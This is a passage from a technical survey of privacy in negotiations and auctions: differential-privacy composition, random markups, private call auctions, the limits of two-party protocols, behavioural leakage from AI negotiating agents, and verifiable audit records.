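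They add that several attackers may collude. The standard definition already allows for an observer who knows every input except the one it is after, and the counterpart in a two-party negotiation is always such an observer. However, protecting several people's inputs jointly does require more noise.

The 2020 paper's guarantees assume an external observer who contributes no input. Ah-Fat and Huth note that if the attacker takes part, the distortion should also depend on the attacker's input. Like those in their earlier work, the guarantees cover only a single run, and they accept that differential privacy handles repeated runs better.

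## Privacy guarantees over many negotiations and in larger markets

Under differential privacy, if each run is ε-private for the seller's limit, then k runs together are at worst kε-private, a rule called composition. Changing the limit can change the probability of each outcome, given the earlier ones, by a factor of at most e^ε. The probability of the whole series is the product of these probabilities, so it can change by a factor of at most e^(kε). This holds even if the buyer chooses each number after seeing the earlier answers.

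Some rules reach this worst case. If a protocol refuses 20% of viable deals at random, choosing independently in each run, every failure quintuples the odds that the seller's limit is too high. The buyer who submits 120 should therefore put the probability that the seller's limit is above 120 at 25% after one failure, 63% after two and 89% after three.

Over many runs, the total loss is usually well below kε. A typical outcome shifts the buyer's odds by less than the maximum, or even in the wrong direction, so the shifts partly cancel out. The advanced composition theorem uses this to prove a total of

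ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1),

in return for adding δ to the guarantee. The first term covers random fluctuations, which grow only with the square root of k. The second covers the average drift towards the truth.

For 100 runs at ε = 0.1, simple addition gives a total of 10, so the buyer's odds could shift by a factor of 22,000. The theorem gives a total of about 6.3 with an added δ of one in a million, so the odds could shift by a factor of about 550, except with a probability of at most δ. A factor of 550 is still weak protection. The theorem is also useful only for many runs and a small ε. With these values of ε and δ, it improves on simple addition only from the 35th run, and at ε = 1 this version never does.

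A seller can instead fix the total ε in advance and divide it among the runs. For the total to stay at 1 over ten checks under simple addition, each check must have an ε of 0.1, at which randomised response is right only 52% of the time. The δ values also add up, so the gradual rule with δ = 0.01 per run guarantees nothing after 100 runs, when the total δ reaches 1. As with a cap on attempts, the seller has to count the runs of everyone who might share answers.

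### Probing through noise

Composition bounds the worst-case privacy loss, but counting the bits revealed is more useful for estimating how long a buyer would need to find the seller's limit.

Randomised response at ε = 1 announces the right answer 73% of the time, so even someone who knew both limits would have 0.84 bits of uncertainty about the announcement. The announcement has only two possible values, so its total entropy is at most 1 bit. Each run therefore reveals at most 0.16 bits about the seller's limit, whatever the buyer submits and whatever it has already learned. Collecting 7 bits takes at least 44 runs, compared with 7 when the answers are exact.

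The buyer can never be certain, because any series of answers could be wrong. A simple method is to run the usual halving search, asking each question 21 times and taking the majority answer. This takes 147 runs and finds the limit 92% of the time. A better method keeps a probability for every possible limit and always submits the number that splits the total probability most evenly. Each answer then provides close to 0.16 bits of information until the buyer has nearly found the limit.

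The leakage falls roughly with the square of ε. At ε = 0.1, an answer carries at most 0.0018 bits, and a buyer needs nearly 3,900 runs. But an honest buyer who runs the protocol once also learns almost nothing.

### A markup drawn once

New noise in every run eventually averages out. A seller can avoid this by drawing the noise once and reusing it. Suppose the seller secretly picks a markup, equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 20, adds it to its limit, and submits the padded limit in every run. With a limit of 60 and a markup of 14, it always submits 74.

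However many times the buyer probes, it can learn only that the padded limit is 74, so the true limit could be anything from 54 to 74. Each outcome depends on the true limit only through the padded one, so no series of outcomes can reveal more than the padded limit does. On the scale from 1 to 128, the padded limit reveals an average of 2.7 of the true limit's 7 bits.

Drawing a new markup in every run would give the same protection against a single probe but not against many. If the seller's true limit is 60, a buyer who submitted 60 would get a yes whenever the markup happened to be 0, and the chance of at least one yes in 100 attempts is 99%. Submitting 59 would never get a yes, so the buyer could learn the limit by finding the lowest number that ever succeeds.

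The markup makes a viable deal fail if the joint surplus is smaller than the markup. About 15% of viable deals fail this way, but they account for only 2% of the possible gain because each had a surplus below 20.

| Seller's protection | Viable deals lost in one run | What unlimited free probes reveal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | The exact limit |
| Randomised response, ε = 1 | 27% | The exact limit, almost certainly |
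| 20% random refusals | 20% | The exact limit, almost certainly |
| New markup in every run | 15% | The exact limit, almost certainly |
| One markup, kept | 15% | A range of up to 21 values |

A secret random markup also protects the seller's limit where ordinary shading doesn't. A buyer who knows the seller's shading formula can reverse it, because each limit leads to a different ask. With a random markup, up to 21 limits lead to the same ask, so even the midpoint rule reveals only the limit plus the markup. If the buyer submits 90 and pays 82, it can work out that the seller asked for 74, but not that the seller's limit was 60.

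This is not pure differential privacy, because a seller with a limit of 75 could never submit 74. Seeing 74 therefore rules out every limit above 74, which no finite ε allows. For neighbouring limits, the guarantee is ε = 0 with δ = 1/21, or about 5%. That guarantee covers the whole series of probes, so it doesn't weaken with each run. To get a pure guarantee, the seller would sometimes have to submit a number below its true limit and risk selling at a loss.

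The seller also has to be careful about when it changes the markup. If its limit falls from 60 to 55 and the markup stays at 14, a buyer who knows both padded limits learns that the limit fell by exactly 5. If the seller draws a new markup while its limit stays the same, the buyer can combine the ranges implied by the two padded limits. From padded limits of 74 and 62, for example, the buyer could work out that the true limit is between 54 and 62.

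### Hiding one trader among many

In a large market, a trader's result can depend on its own limit without revealing much to anyone else. Joint differential privacy, a version of the guarantee designed for this, requires that changing one trader's report changes the probability of any combination of results for all the *other* traders by a factor of at most e^ε. The trader's own result may change completely. For example, a seller whose limit is above the market price doesn't sell, but the other traders don't need to learn this.

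This relaxation does not help when there are only two traders, because the only other trader is the counterpart, whose result is the deal itself. Requiring that the buyer's chance of getting the good hardly depend on the seller's limit again conflicts with voluntary trade.

Diana, Elzayn and colleagues (2020), in *Differentially Private Call Auctions and Market Impact*, apply joint differential privacy to call auctions, the double auctions that the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq use to set opening and closing prices. Traders already try to hide their intentions by splitting large orders or using private exchanges called dark pools, but each of these methods protects against only certain kinds of detection. One of the proposed auctions works as follows when each trader wants to buy or sell one share:

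1. For each possible price, the exchange counts how many trades could take place. This is the number of willing sellers or willing buyers, whichever is smaller. It then draws a price at random, with each additional trade multiplying a price's chance by e^(ε/2).
2. Every trader has a lottery number that doesn't depend on its limit. The exchange draws a cutoff for each side at random, favouring cutoffs that admit about as many willing traders as there are possible trades.
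3. The exchange buys from every willing seller and sells to every willing buyer whose lottery number qualifies. If the two sides don't match, it makes up the difference from its own stock.

The auction draws the price and the two cutoffs at random, each with ε-differential privacy, so by composition the three draws together are 3ε-differentially private. Each trader's result depends only on these draws and the trader's own report. Traders who pool their results therefore learn nothing about another trader's report beyond what the three draws reveal, which makes the whole auction 3ε-jointly differentially private.

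The exchange has to hold some stock because, if it always matched buyers and sellers exactly, all the other traders could count their own trades and deduce whether the last trader had traded. The exchange acts as the third party that a two-party deal lacks, and it bears the risk that the shares it holds will lose value.

Diana and colleagues prove how much trade this prevents. Let n be the number of traders, V the number of possible prices and α a small chance of failure. With probability at least 1 − 3α, the auction completes all but 2 ln(V/α)/ε + 4 ln(n/α)/ε of the trades possible at the best single price. With probability at least 1 − 2α, the exchange's net position is at most 8 ln(n/α)/ε shares.

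Suppose ε is 0.1 for each draw, α is 0.01, and equal numbers of buyers and sellers have limits spread evenly from 1 to 128. With 10,000 traders, about 2,500 trades are possible, and the auction might lose up to 740 of them, or 30%. With a million traders, about 250,000 trades are possible, and it loses at most 930, or 0.4%. The noise needed to hide one trader hardly grows with the market. In a market of two, at most one trade can be lost anyway, so the bound is uninformative.

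No private method can do much better, because in some markets any differentially private way of choosing the price loses on the order of 1/ε trades, even if a small δ is allowed. In simulations, the auctions usually did much better than their worst-case guarantees.

The privacy guarantee does less to encourage honesty. A trader can gain at most (e^(3ε) − 1)V on average by misreporting its limit. At ε = 0.1, this bound is 45 on a scale of 128, which is too large to discourage lying. At ε = 0.01, it falls to 3.9, but the market of a million traders might then lose 3.7% of its trades.

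Large traders also get less protection, because the guarantee is k times weaker for someone who trades k shares. At ε = 0.01, an order for 100 shares has a total ε of 3. Entering later auctions with the same limit adds to the total in the same way.

### Learning a price from past traders

Di Gregorio, Fusco and colleagues' broker also relies on having many past pairs, whose limits it uses to learn a trading rule. Without privacy protection, it would post the price that would have produced the most gain for those pairs. When two prices are almost equally good, changing a single pair can switch the broker from one to the other, so its choice can reveal something about that pair. The private version draws a price at random from a fixed grid, using the same kind of weighted draw as the call auction. Prices that would have done well for past pairs are exponentially more likely to be drawn, but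 changing one pair alters the probabilities only slightly.

Di Gregorio and colleagues prove how many past pairs are enough if limits don't bunch too closely. Suppose limits range from 0 to 1 and no combination is more than twice as likely as it would be if they were spread evenly. With ε at 0.1, about 2.1 million pairs are enough for a 95% chance of finding a price whose average gain is within 0.01 of the best. The extra pairs needed for privacy make up less than a tenth of this total, and that share shrinks as the broker aims for more accuracy. The share doesn't shrink for a broker that wants to maximise its own profit, because the number of extra pairs it needs for privacy grows as fast with accuracy as the number it needs for learning.

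If limits can bunch together arbitrarily closely, private learning may be impossible. Suppose there are many markets, each with a narrow range of good prices, and these ranges do not overlap. If a broker has data on 100 past pairs, replacing them one at a time can turn any market's data into any other's. If the broker has at least a one-in-three chance of finding a good price in each market, then at ε = 0.1 it must also pick a price in that market's range with probability at least e^(−10)/3, or about 1 in 66,000, when its data come from any other market. With more than 66,000 markets, these probabilities would add up to more than 1, which is impossible. The proof needs an unlimited supply of possible prices. If only 128 prices exist, the broker can put them all on its grid and, with enough data, learn the best one privately.

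### Two parties with nobody to trust

The exchange and the broker both see the traders' figures. Two parties can avoid showing their figures to anyone by exchanging messages directly, but differential privacy must then cover every message as well as the result. Covering every message makes the result less accurate if the guarantee has to hold against an observer with unlimited computing power.

In *On the Geometry of Two-Party Differentially-Private Protocols*, Goyal, Mironov and colleagues calculate how much accuracy is lost without a trusted mediator when the result is a single yes-or-no answer. At ε = 1, a mediator can tell the two firms whether both would agree to merge and be right at least 73% of the time. If each firm instead randomises its own answer and sends it to the other, the result may be right only 53% of the time. A better protocol raises this to 64%, which they prove is the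 maximum for any exchange of messages. If the firms want to know whether their answers differ, the maximum is 61%.

Every yes-or-no rule that depends on both inputs contains one of these two questions. For example, if the seller's limit is 60 or 90 and the buyer's is 50 or 70, a deal is viable only when the seller's is 60 and the buyer's is 70. This has the same structure as the merger question, so 64% is also the most that two parties can guarantee when checking whether a deal is viable.

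The loss is much greater when the inputs have many components, as when the two companies count the contract clauses on which their answers differ. *The Limits of Two-Party Differential Privacy* (McGregor, Mironov and colleagues, 2011) proves that for n clauses the error must be of order √n, apart from a logarithmic factor. For 10,000 clauses that is about 100, while a mediator's error would still be about 1 at ε = 1.

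This is because a private conversation must leave each answer uncertain, even to someone who knows all the company's other answers. The number of differences combines 10,000 of these uncertainties, which would typically add up to an error of about √10,000, or 100, if they were independent. The full proof is harder because the answers can depend on one another.

The loss can be even greater for other functions. McGregor and colleagues constructed one that a mediator can compute with a small constant error, while the error of two parties without a mediator grows in proportion to n. They first claimed that this was also true if the guarantee included a small δ, but the proof contained a mistake. Chen, Ghazi and colleagues (2020), in *On Distributed Differential Privacy and Counting Distinct Elements*, settled the question with a different function, which divides the two lists into blocks, computes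 a yes-or-no answer for each block and adds up the answers. They proved that the two parties' error is at least of order n/log n even with a small δ. Since an error of n is trivial to achieve, a private conversation is almost useless for computing this function.

All these results protect only one clause at a time. By composition, the guarantee for a company's whole list could be as weak as 10,000ε. If the pattern of answers is the secret, even a very accurate private count may not be safe enough.

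Secure computation avoids these limits by imitating a mediator, but its guarantee holds only against adversaries with realistic computing power, and some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Goyal and colleagues prove that noticeably exceeding the limits for yes-or-no answers requires at least one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Haitner and colleagues describe later work showing that exceeding the limit requires more when the question is whether two answers differ. Any protocol that does so could be used to build oblivious transfer, the technique that supplies the keys for garbled circuits.

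Quantum communication may offer another way around the limits. In *Quantum Advantage for Two-Party Differential Privacy* (Alabi and Khabiboulline, 2026), each company adds its own random number to the count, so neither can remove all the noise. The first company encodes its answers and its random number in a quantum state and sends it to the second. The second company computes the noisy count into the state and sends the state back. The first then measures it and announces the result. The encoded states for different lists overlap slightly, so if the second company learns anything about the list, it can't return exactly the state that the protocol requires. At ε = 1, the expected error is about 1.7 however many clauses there are, and the guarantee holds however much computing power anyone has.

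However, privacy depends on the second company returning the state as instructed. If it measured the state instead of returning it, it could distinguish lists that differ in one answer. Two negotiators who distrust each other can't rule this out. For parties who might cheat this way, Alabi and Khabiboulline offer only a form of randomised response, with an expected error of up to 98 for 10,000 clauses. Nobody yet knows whether quantum communication can improve on that.

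## When offers, timing and audit records are also visible

Secure computation and enclaves hide everything that happens before the outcome. Many negotiators, including AI agents, exchange offers directly, so the counterpart also sees each offer, how long it took and how many rounds came before it. Even a sealed negotiation can reveal more than its outcome if someone later releases a log to prove the agents followed their rules.

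On the scale from 1 to 128, a single offer can take any of 128 values, so the log₂(m) bound allows it to reveal a 7-bit limit in full.

### Concessions, delays and rounds

Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, lists four things that can reveal an AI agent's limit: how quickly it replies, the shape of its path of concessions, the size of each concession, and the number of rounds before its offers settle. In one example, an agent negotiates a health insurance premium for Alice, whose secret budget is $3,000. Cryptography stops the insurer from reading that figure, but the insurer sees the agent offer $2,600, then $2,850, then $2,950. The second increase is 40% of the first, and if later increases keep shrinking at that rate, the offers will level off at about $3,017. The insurer can therefore estimate the budget closely without breaking the encryption.

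Delays can reveal a limit even when the offers are hidden. Suppose a sealed program announces only whether a deal is viable, but finds out by raising a trial price from zero by one unit per second until it reaches the seller's limit. A buyer who waits 60 seconds for the answer knows that the limit is 60. The number of rounds can also leak information. If a yes-or-no answer can arrive after any of ten rounds, and the parties can see which round it was, there are 20 possible results, and they can reveal up to 4.3 bits instead of 1. A protocol can close this leak by always waiting for the longest possible running time before announcing the result.

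### Adding noise to an agent's offers

Rani simulated 3,000 negotiations in which agents had secret budgets between $2,000 and $8,000 and raised their offers along a preset curve. Rani then used three machine-learning models to predict each budget from what an observer would see. A prediction counted as correct if it was within $300 of the actual budget, or 5% of the range. Always guessing the middle of the range would be right about 10% of the time.

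As a defence, Rani added random noise to the offers, with more in the early rounds than in the later ones.

| | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guesses, gradient-boosted trees | 81.7% | 38.5% |
| Correct guesses, random forest | 83.3% | 40.2% |
| Correct guesses, neural network | 83.0% | 32.5% |
| Negotiations that succeeded | 97.0% | 90.4% |
| Final price as a share of the budget | 89.0% | 90.8% |

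The negotiations also took 43% longer. Rani counts the higher final price as a slight gain in utility, but it is a loss for a buyer with a maximum budget. With four times as much noise, the models' average accuracy fell to 26.5%, and the final price rose to 95% of the budget.

These accuracy figures probably overstate the protection, because the models had learned only from agents that didn't add noise. Rani also tested a neural network that adapted to the noise, and it was right 34.1% of the time. But the random forest was more accurate even without adapting, so a stronger attacker could probably beat both.

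The high accuracy without noise is partly due to how the agents bargain. Their offers follow a curve designed to reach the budget in the last round. With three rounds and equal steps, for example, an agent might offer $2,600, $2,800 and then its full budget of $3,000. An observer who knows the curve can work out the budget after two offers, just as a buyer can work out a seller's limit by reversing the seller's shading formula. A negotiator who stopped short of its limit would reveal less about it.

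### Does the noise give differential privacy?

Rani presents the method as differentially private, but the guarantee doesn't cover the experiments. Whenever noise pushed an offer above the secret budget, the agent lowered the offer to match the budget. An offer of $3,000 therefore rules out every budget below $3,000, which differential privacy doesn't allow for any finite ε. Rani acknowledges this leak, and the privacy proof assumes that agents cap offers at a public ceiling instead.

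The problem is worst in the last round, when the planned offer is the budget itself. Half the time, the noise pushes that offer above the budget, and the agent then offers exactly its budget. The noise in that round has a standard deviation of 0.05, where the full range of budgets is 1. An observer who guessed that the budget equals the last-round offer would be within the study's tolerance 84% of the time. The trained models did much worse, perhaps because many negotiations ended before the last round.

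A public ceiling would fix the proof, but half of all last-round offers would then be more than the buyer could pay. A randomised outcome creates the same conflict between privacy and voluntary trade.

The stated ε is also too small. Rani calculates each round's ε as Δ/σ, where Δ is the largest difference between two budgets that the guarantee covers and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. For this kind of noise, the standard formula multiplies that by √(2 ln(1.25/δ)), which is 4.8 when δ is one in 100,000. Leaving out this factor makes the protection look stronger than it is, although Rani calls the shorter formula conservative.

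Even the shorter formula gives a weak privacy guarantee. In the experiments, Δ was 1 and the noise started from a maximum of 0.25. If the noise falls linearly over three rounds, with a floor of 0.05, the values of σ are 0.167, 0.083 and 0.05, which give privacy losses of 6, 12 and 20. By simple composition, these add up to 38, so the offers could multiply an observer's odds of one budget against another by as much as e^38, or about 30 million billion. If the guarantee covered only budgets up to $300 apart, the total would fall to 1.9, or about 9 with the missing factor restored. Rani concedes that the total may be large and relies on the measured fall in accuracy as practical evidence.

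Rani's observer is passive, but a real counterpart chooses its replies. A seller could refuse every offer until the last round, when the agent is due to offer its whole budget. The noise also doesn't affect response times, which the observer sees too.

A buyer can get better protection by adapting the seller's method of drawing a secret markup once and keeping it. If the buyer subtracts a random amount from its budget and gives its agent only the reduced figure, the agent's offers, delays and refusals can't reveal more than that figure.

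### The privacy-approximation ratio

*Approximate Privacy* (Feigenbaum, Jaggard and Schapira, 2009) uses a ratio to measure how much a whole process reveals beyond its outcome. The ratio is the number of secret values that fit the outcome, divided by the number that fit both the outcome and the messages. A ratio of 1 means the messages revealed nothing extra. When all the values are equally likely, the base-2 logarithm of the ratio is the number of extra bits the messages revealed.

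Their first case is the millionaires' problem, in which two people want to know which of them is richer. Checking whether a deal is viable is the same problem, with the buyer's and seller's limits in place of wealth. Without cryptography, the two parties could each say which half of the range their limit is in. If they give the same answer, they divide that half and repeat until their answers differ.

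If the buyer's limit is 90 and the seller's is 60, their first answers differ, because 60 is in the lower half of the range and 90 is in the upper half. The buyer learns that the seller's limit is at most 64. From the outcome alone, it would know only that the limit is at most 90, so the ratio is 90/64, or 1.4. If the seller's limit is 85, the parties divide the range four times. The buyer then knows that the limit is between 81 and 88, so the ratio is 90/8, or 11.25, and the messages have revealed 3.5 extra bits.

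For limits with k bits, this method's average ratio is k/2 + 1, which is 4.5 on the scale from 1 to 128. Feigenbaum and colleagues prove that in any process where the parties exchange plain messages without randomness, the worst pair of limits produces a ratio of at least 2^(k/2), or 11.3 on this scale.

An outsider who hears the messages gains far more, relative to the outcome, with an average ratio of at least 127.5 whatever method the parties use. If two parties with limits of 60 sent the same messages as two parties with limits of 61, a seller at 61 and a buyer at 60 would send those messages too, because each party chooses its messages from its own limit and what it has heard. The process would then wrongly treat their deal as viable. Each pair of equal limits must therefore produce a different set of messages, so an outsider can divide the viable deals into at least 128 groups.

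Second-price auctions show how privacy can depend on speed. With two bidders, the outcome already includes the losing bid, because the winner pays it. An auctioneer who raises the price one step at a time until someone drops out learns nothing else, but may need 128 steps. Halving the range of possible bids at each step is much faster but reveals more. The table gives the average ratio for the auctioneer when each bid is equally likely to be any of 128 values.

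| Method | Average ratio |
|---|---|
| Price rises one step at a time | 1 |
| One halving, then a rising price | 1.7 |
| Up to three halvings, then a rising price | 2.9 |
| Halving throughout | 4.5 |
| Sealed bids that the auctioneer reads | 85.3 |

The ratio doesn't account for how far apart the remaining values are. Eight adjacent limits count as much as eight spread across the whole range, although a negotiator who has narrowed a limit to 81–88 knows nearly all they need. Feigenbaum and colleagues suggest variants that take distance into account. They also note that secure computation can avoid the loss of privacy, if the parties accept its overhead and its assumptions about what computers can't do.

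### Finding the unnecessary question

Contextual privacy, Haupt and Hitzig's standard for what an auctioneer may learn, gives a pass or fail instead of a ratio. A process fails if changing one bidder's value, with the others fixed, can change the auctioneer's record of questions and answers without changing the result, because the auctioneer has then learned something it didn't need.

Suppose three bidders in a descending first-price auction, where the winner pays its own bid, would bid 90, 70 and 50. The price stops falling at 90, so the auctioneer learns the winning bid exactly, but that bid is also the price paid. Changing the 70 to 60 would alter neither the result nor any bidder's answer, so the auction passes the test.

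Suppose the auctioneer runs a second-price auction by asking one bidder at a time. Ann and Bob each bid either 50 or 70. Carol bids 120, so she wins and pays the higher of their two bids.

| | Bob bids 50 | Bob bids 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Ann bids 50 | Carol pays 50 | Carol pays 70 |
| Ann bids 70 | Carol pays 70 | Carol pays 70 |

The auctioneer has to find out whether at least one of Ann and Bob bids 70, so it must ask one of them first. If it asks Ann first and Bob turns out to bid 70, Ann's answer made no difference. If it asks Bob first, the same problem arises when Ann bids 70. No order of questions avoids this, so the second-price auction fails whenever there are at least three bidders and three possible values.

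The auctioneer can avoid the problem if it can get answers about the group without learning who gave them. It raises a price and asks each time whether exactly one bidder would pay more. Once the answer is yes, the auctioneer has found the price and only then asks who the bidder is. This fails if the two highest bids are equal, because the answer is then never yes.

Haupt and Hitzig illustrate the idea with anonymous sealed envelopes, one from each bidder for each price. The auctioneer opens them in order of price and returns the unopened ones, so the winner can check that its full value stayed secret. But by counting the yeses at each price, the auctioneer can see where every loser dropped out, though not which loser it was. To pass the test, the auctioneer must learn only whether exactly one bidder said yes, not how many did.

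A mediator in an ordinary sale faces the same difficulty. Suppose it posts a price of 70 and announces a deal only if both sides accept. If it asks the seller first and the buyer then refuses, it has learned the seller's answer unnecessarily. Asking the buyer first would have avoided this, because the buyer's refusal alone rules out a deal. More generally, Haupt and Hitzig find that when some unnecessary disclosure is unavoidable, the designer has to choose whom to protect and should question those people as late as possible.

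### Why a hidden process needs checking

Hiding information from the person who runs a negotiation can make cheating easier. *Protecting Losers Undermines Auction Credibility* (Nakamura and Okamoto, 2026) gives the example of a second-price auction with bids of 100, 10 and 1. The seller privately asks bidders about falling prices and stops at 10, so it never learns how low the third bid is. But it learns the winner's bid of 100 before it finds the price the winner should pay. It can then charge the winner 100 and claim that a rival bid the same, and nobody can tell from their own messages that this is false. If three bidders' values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, this cheating earns the seller about 25 more per auction on average.

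They prove that the conflict holds for all auctions with at least three bidders and three possible values, if the seller asks its questions privately and without randomness. If such an auction hides how far the lower losing bids are below the price, the seller always has a way to overcharge without detection.

A shared record can prevent the seller from overstating the price. At the end of the auction, the seller announces to everyone the price and the name of the losing bidder who set it. If the seller falsely claimed a price of 100, it would have to name a loser who had agreed to pay 100, and no such bidder exists. The record keeps the lowest bid secret but reveals to every bidder what the named loser was willing to pay.

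### Audit records as further outputs

The same applies to evidence that AI agents negotiated by the rules. If a log, proof or statistic reaches the counterpart, its leakage has to be measured together with that of the outcome.

A seemingly harmless statistic can reveal the other side's exact limit. Suppose a buyer with a limit of 90 pays 72, and the platform reports that the buyer's agent captured 60% of the available gain. The buyer gained 18, so the total gain was 30 and the seller's limit was 60. If the platform rounded the figure to the nearest 10%, the buyer would still know the seller's limit was between 58 and 62.

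The order in which an auction lists its winners can also reveal how their bids compare. Xu, Chen and Zhong (2019), in *Privacy-preserving Double Auction Mechanism Based on Homomorphic Encryption and Sorting Networks*, designed an auction that sorts encrypted bids to find the winners. Decrypting the winners' names in sorted order would expose this ranking, so they shuffle the names first.

Audit records can also remove the protection that deliberate randomness provides. If a protocol refuses some viable deals at random and the log shows which refusals were random, a buyer whose deal is refused will know for certain whether the seller's limit was above the number the buyer submitted. The auditor needs evidence that the protocol drew its random numbers properly, but the buyer must not see those numbers.

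### Proving compliance without publishing the record

Parkes, Rabin and colleagues (2006), in *Practical Secrecy-Preserving, Verifiably Correct and Trustworthy Auctions*, point out that publishing every bid would let anyone check an auction, at a cost in privacy. They designed a system that proves the result instead:

1. Before the deadline, each bidder commits to an encrypted bid that it can't later change and that even the auctioneer can't yet read.
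2. After the deadline, the bidders release the encrypted bids. The auctioneer decrypts them in private and works out the winner and the price.
3. The auctioneer publishes zero-knowledge proofs, which show that the result follows from the encrypted bids without revealing them.

Anyone can check the proofs, and the public learns only what the winner's identity and payment imply. With 100 bidders, an ordinary PC of the time took about two hours to prepare an auction and less than half an hour to verify it.

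Two negotiators could use the same approach to prove that a price was the rounded midpoint of the limits they had committed to. If the proof would succeed for every pair of limits that leads to that price, the counterpart learns nothing new from its success. An enclave's attestation also reveals nothing new if it identifies only the program, not the data. But neither the proof nor the attestation can show that an AI agent bargained well for its user, because no formula defines what the agent should have done.

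A proof that an agent followed a rule can still leak information about a secret limit if the rule refers to that limit. Suppose a buyer's agent must never offer more than 90% of its budget, and it has offered 81. A seller who sees a certificate that the agent obeyed this rule can infer that the budget is at least 90. The parties should therefore decide before the talks what to certify, and check what each certificate would imply.

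### Auditors and counterparts

Answering some questions about an AI agent's conduct requires reading the full record. The parties could give the record to an auditor and withhold it from each other, but the auditor would then learn both limits. In Parkes and colleagues' system, the auctioneer can likewise read every bid after the deadline, and only its contracts and reputation discourage it from passing the bids on. The researchers chose this design for simplicity, and suggest trusted hardware where bidders need stronger secrecy.

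Gao and Tang (2025), in *Private From Whom?*, show that such a choice can be unavoidable. They study auctions in which the auctioneer communicates with each bidder separately and without randomness. Once a process reveals no more than it needs to, revealing less to the bidders means revealing more to the auctioneer, and vice versa. But some processes, such as the sealed-bid second-price auction, reveal more than they need to, and another process could improve on them.

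An auditor who sees many negotiations could also learn how particular users and AI models bargain, which would be valuable to their future counterparts. Running the audit inside an enclave and releasing only a pass or fail would limit what the auditor learns. Each verdict gives the counterpart at most one more bit of information, but a counterpart who can request audits repeatedly, or choose what they test, can use them to probe for the other side's private information.

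Deleting the record avoids these risks but makes later checks impossible. In Stephenson and colleagues' NDAI scheme, the enclave deletes the session when talks fail, so an inventor who suspects their agent disclosed too little has nothing to show an auditor. The enclave could run agreed checks before deleting the session, but the parties would have to know in advance what might go wrong.
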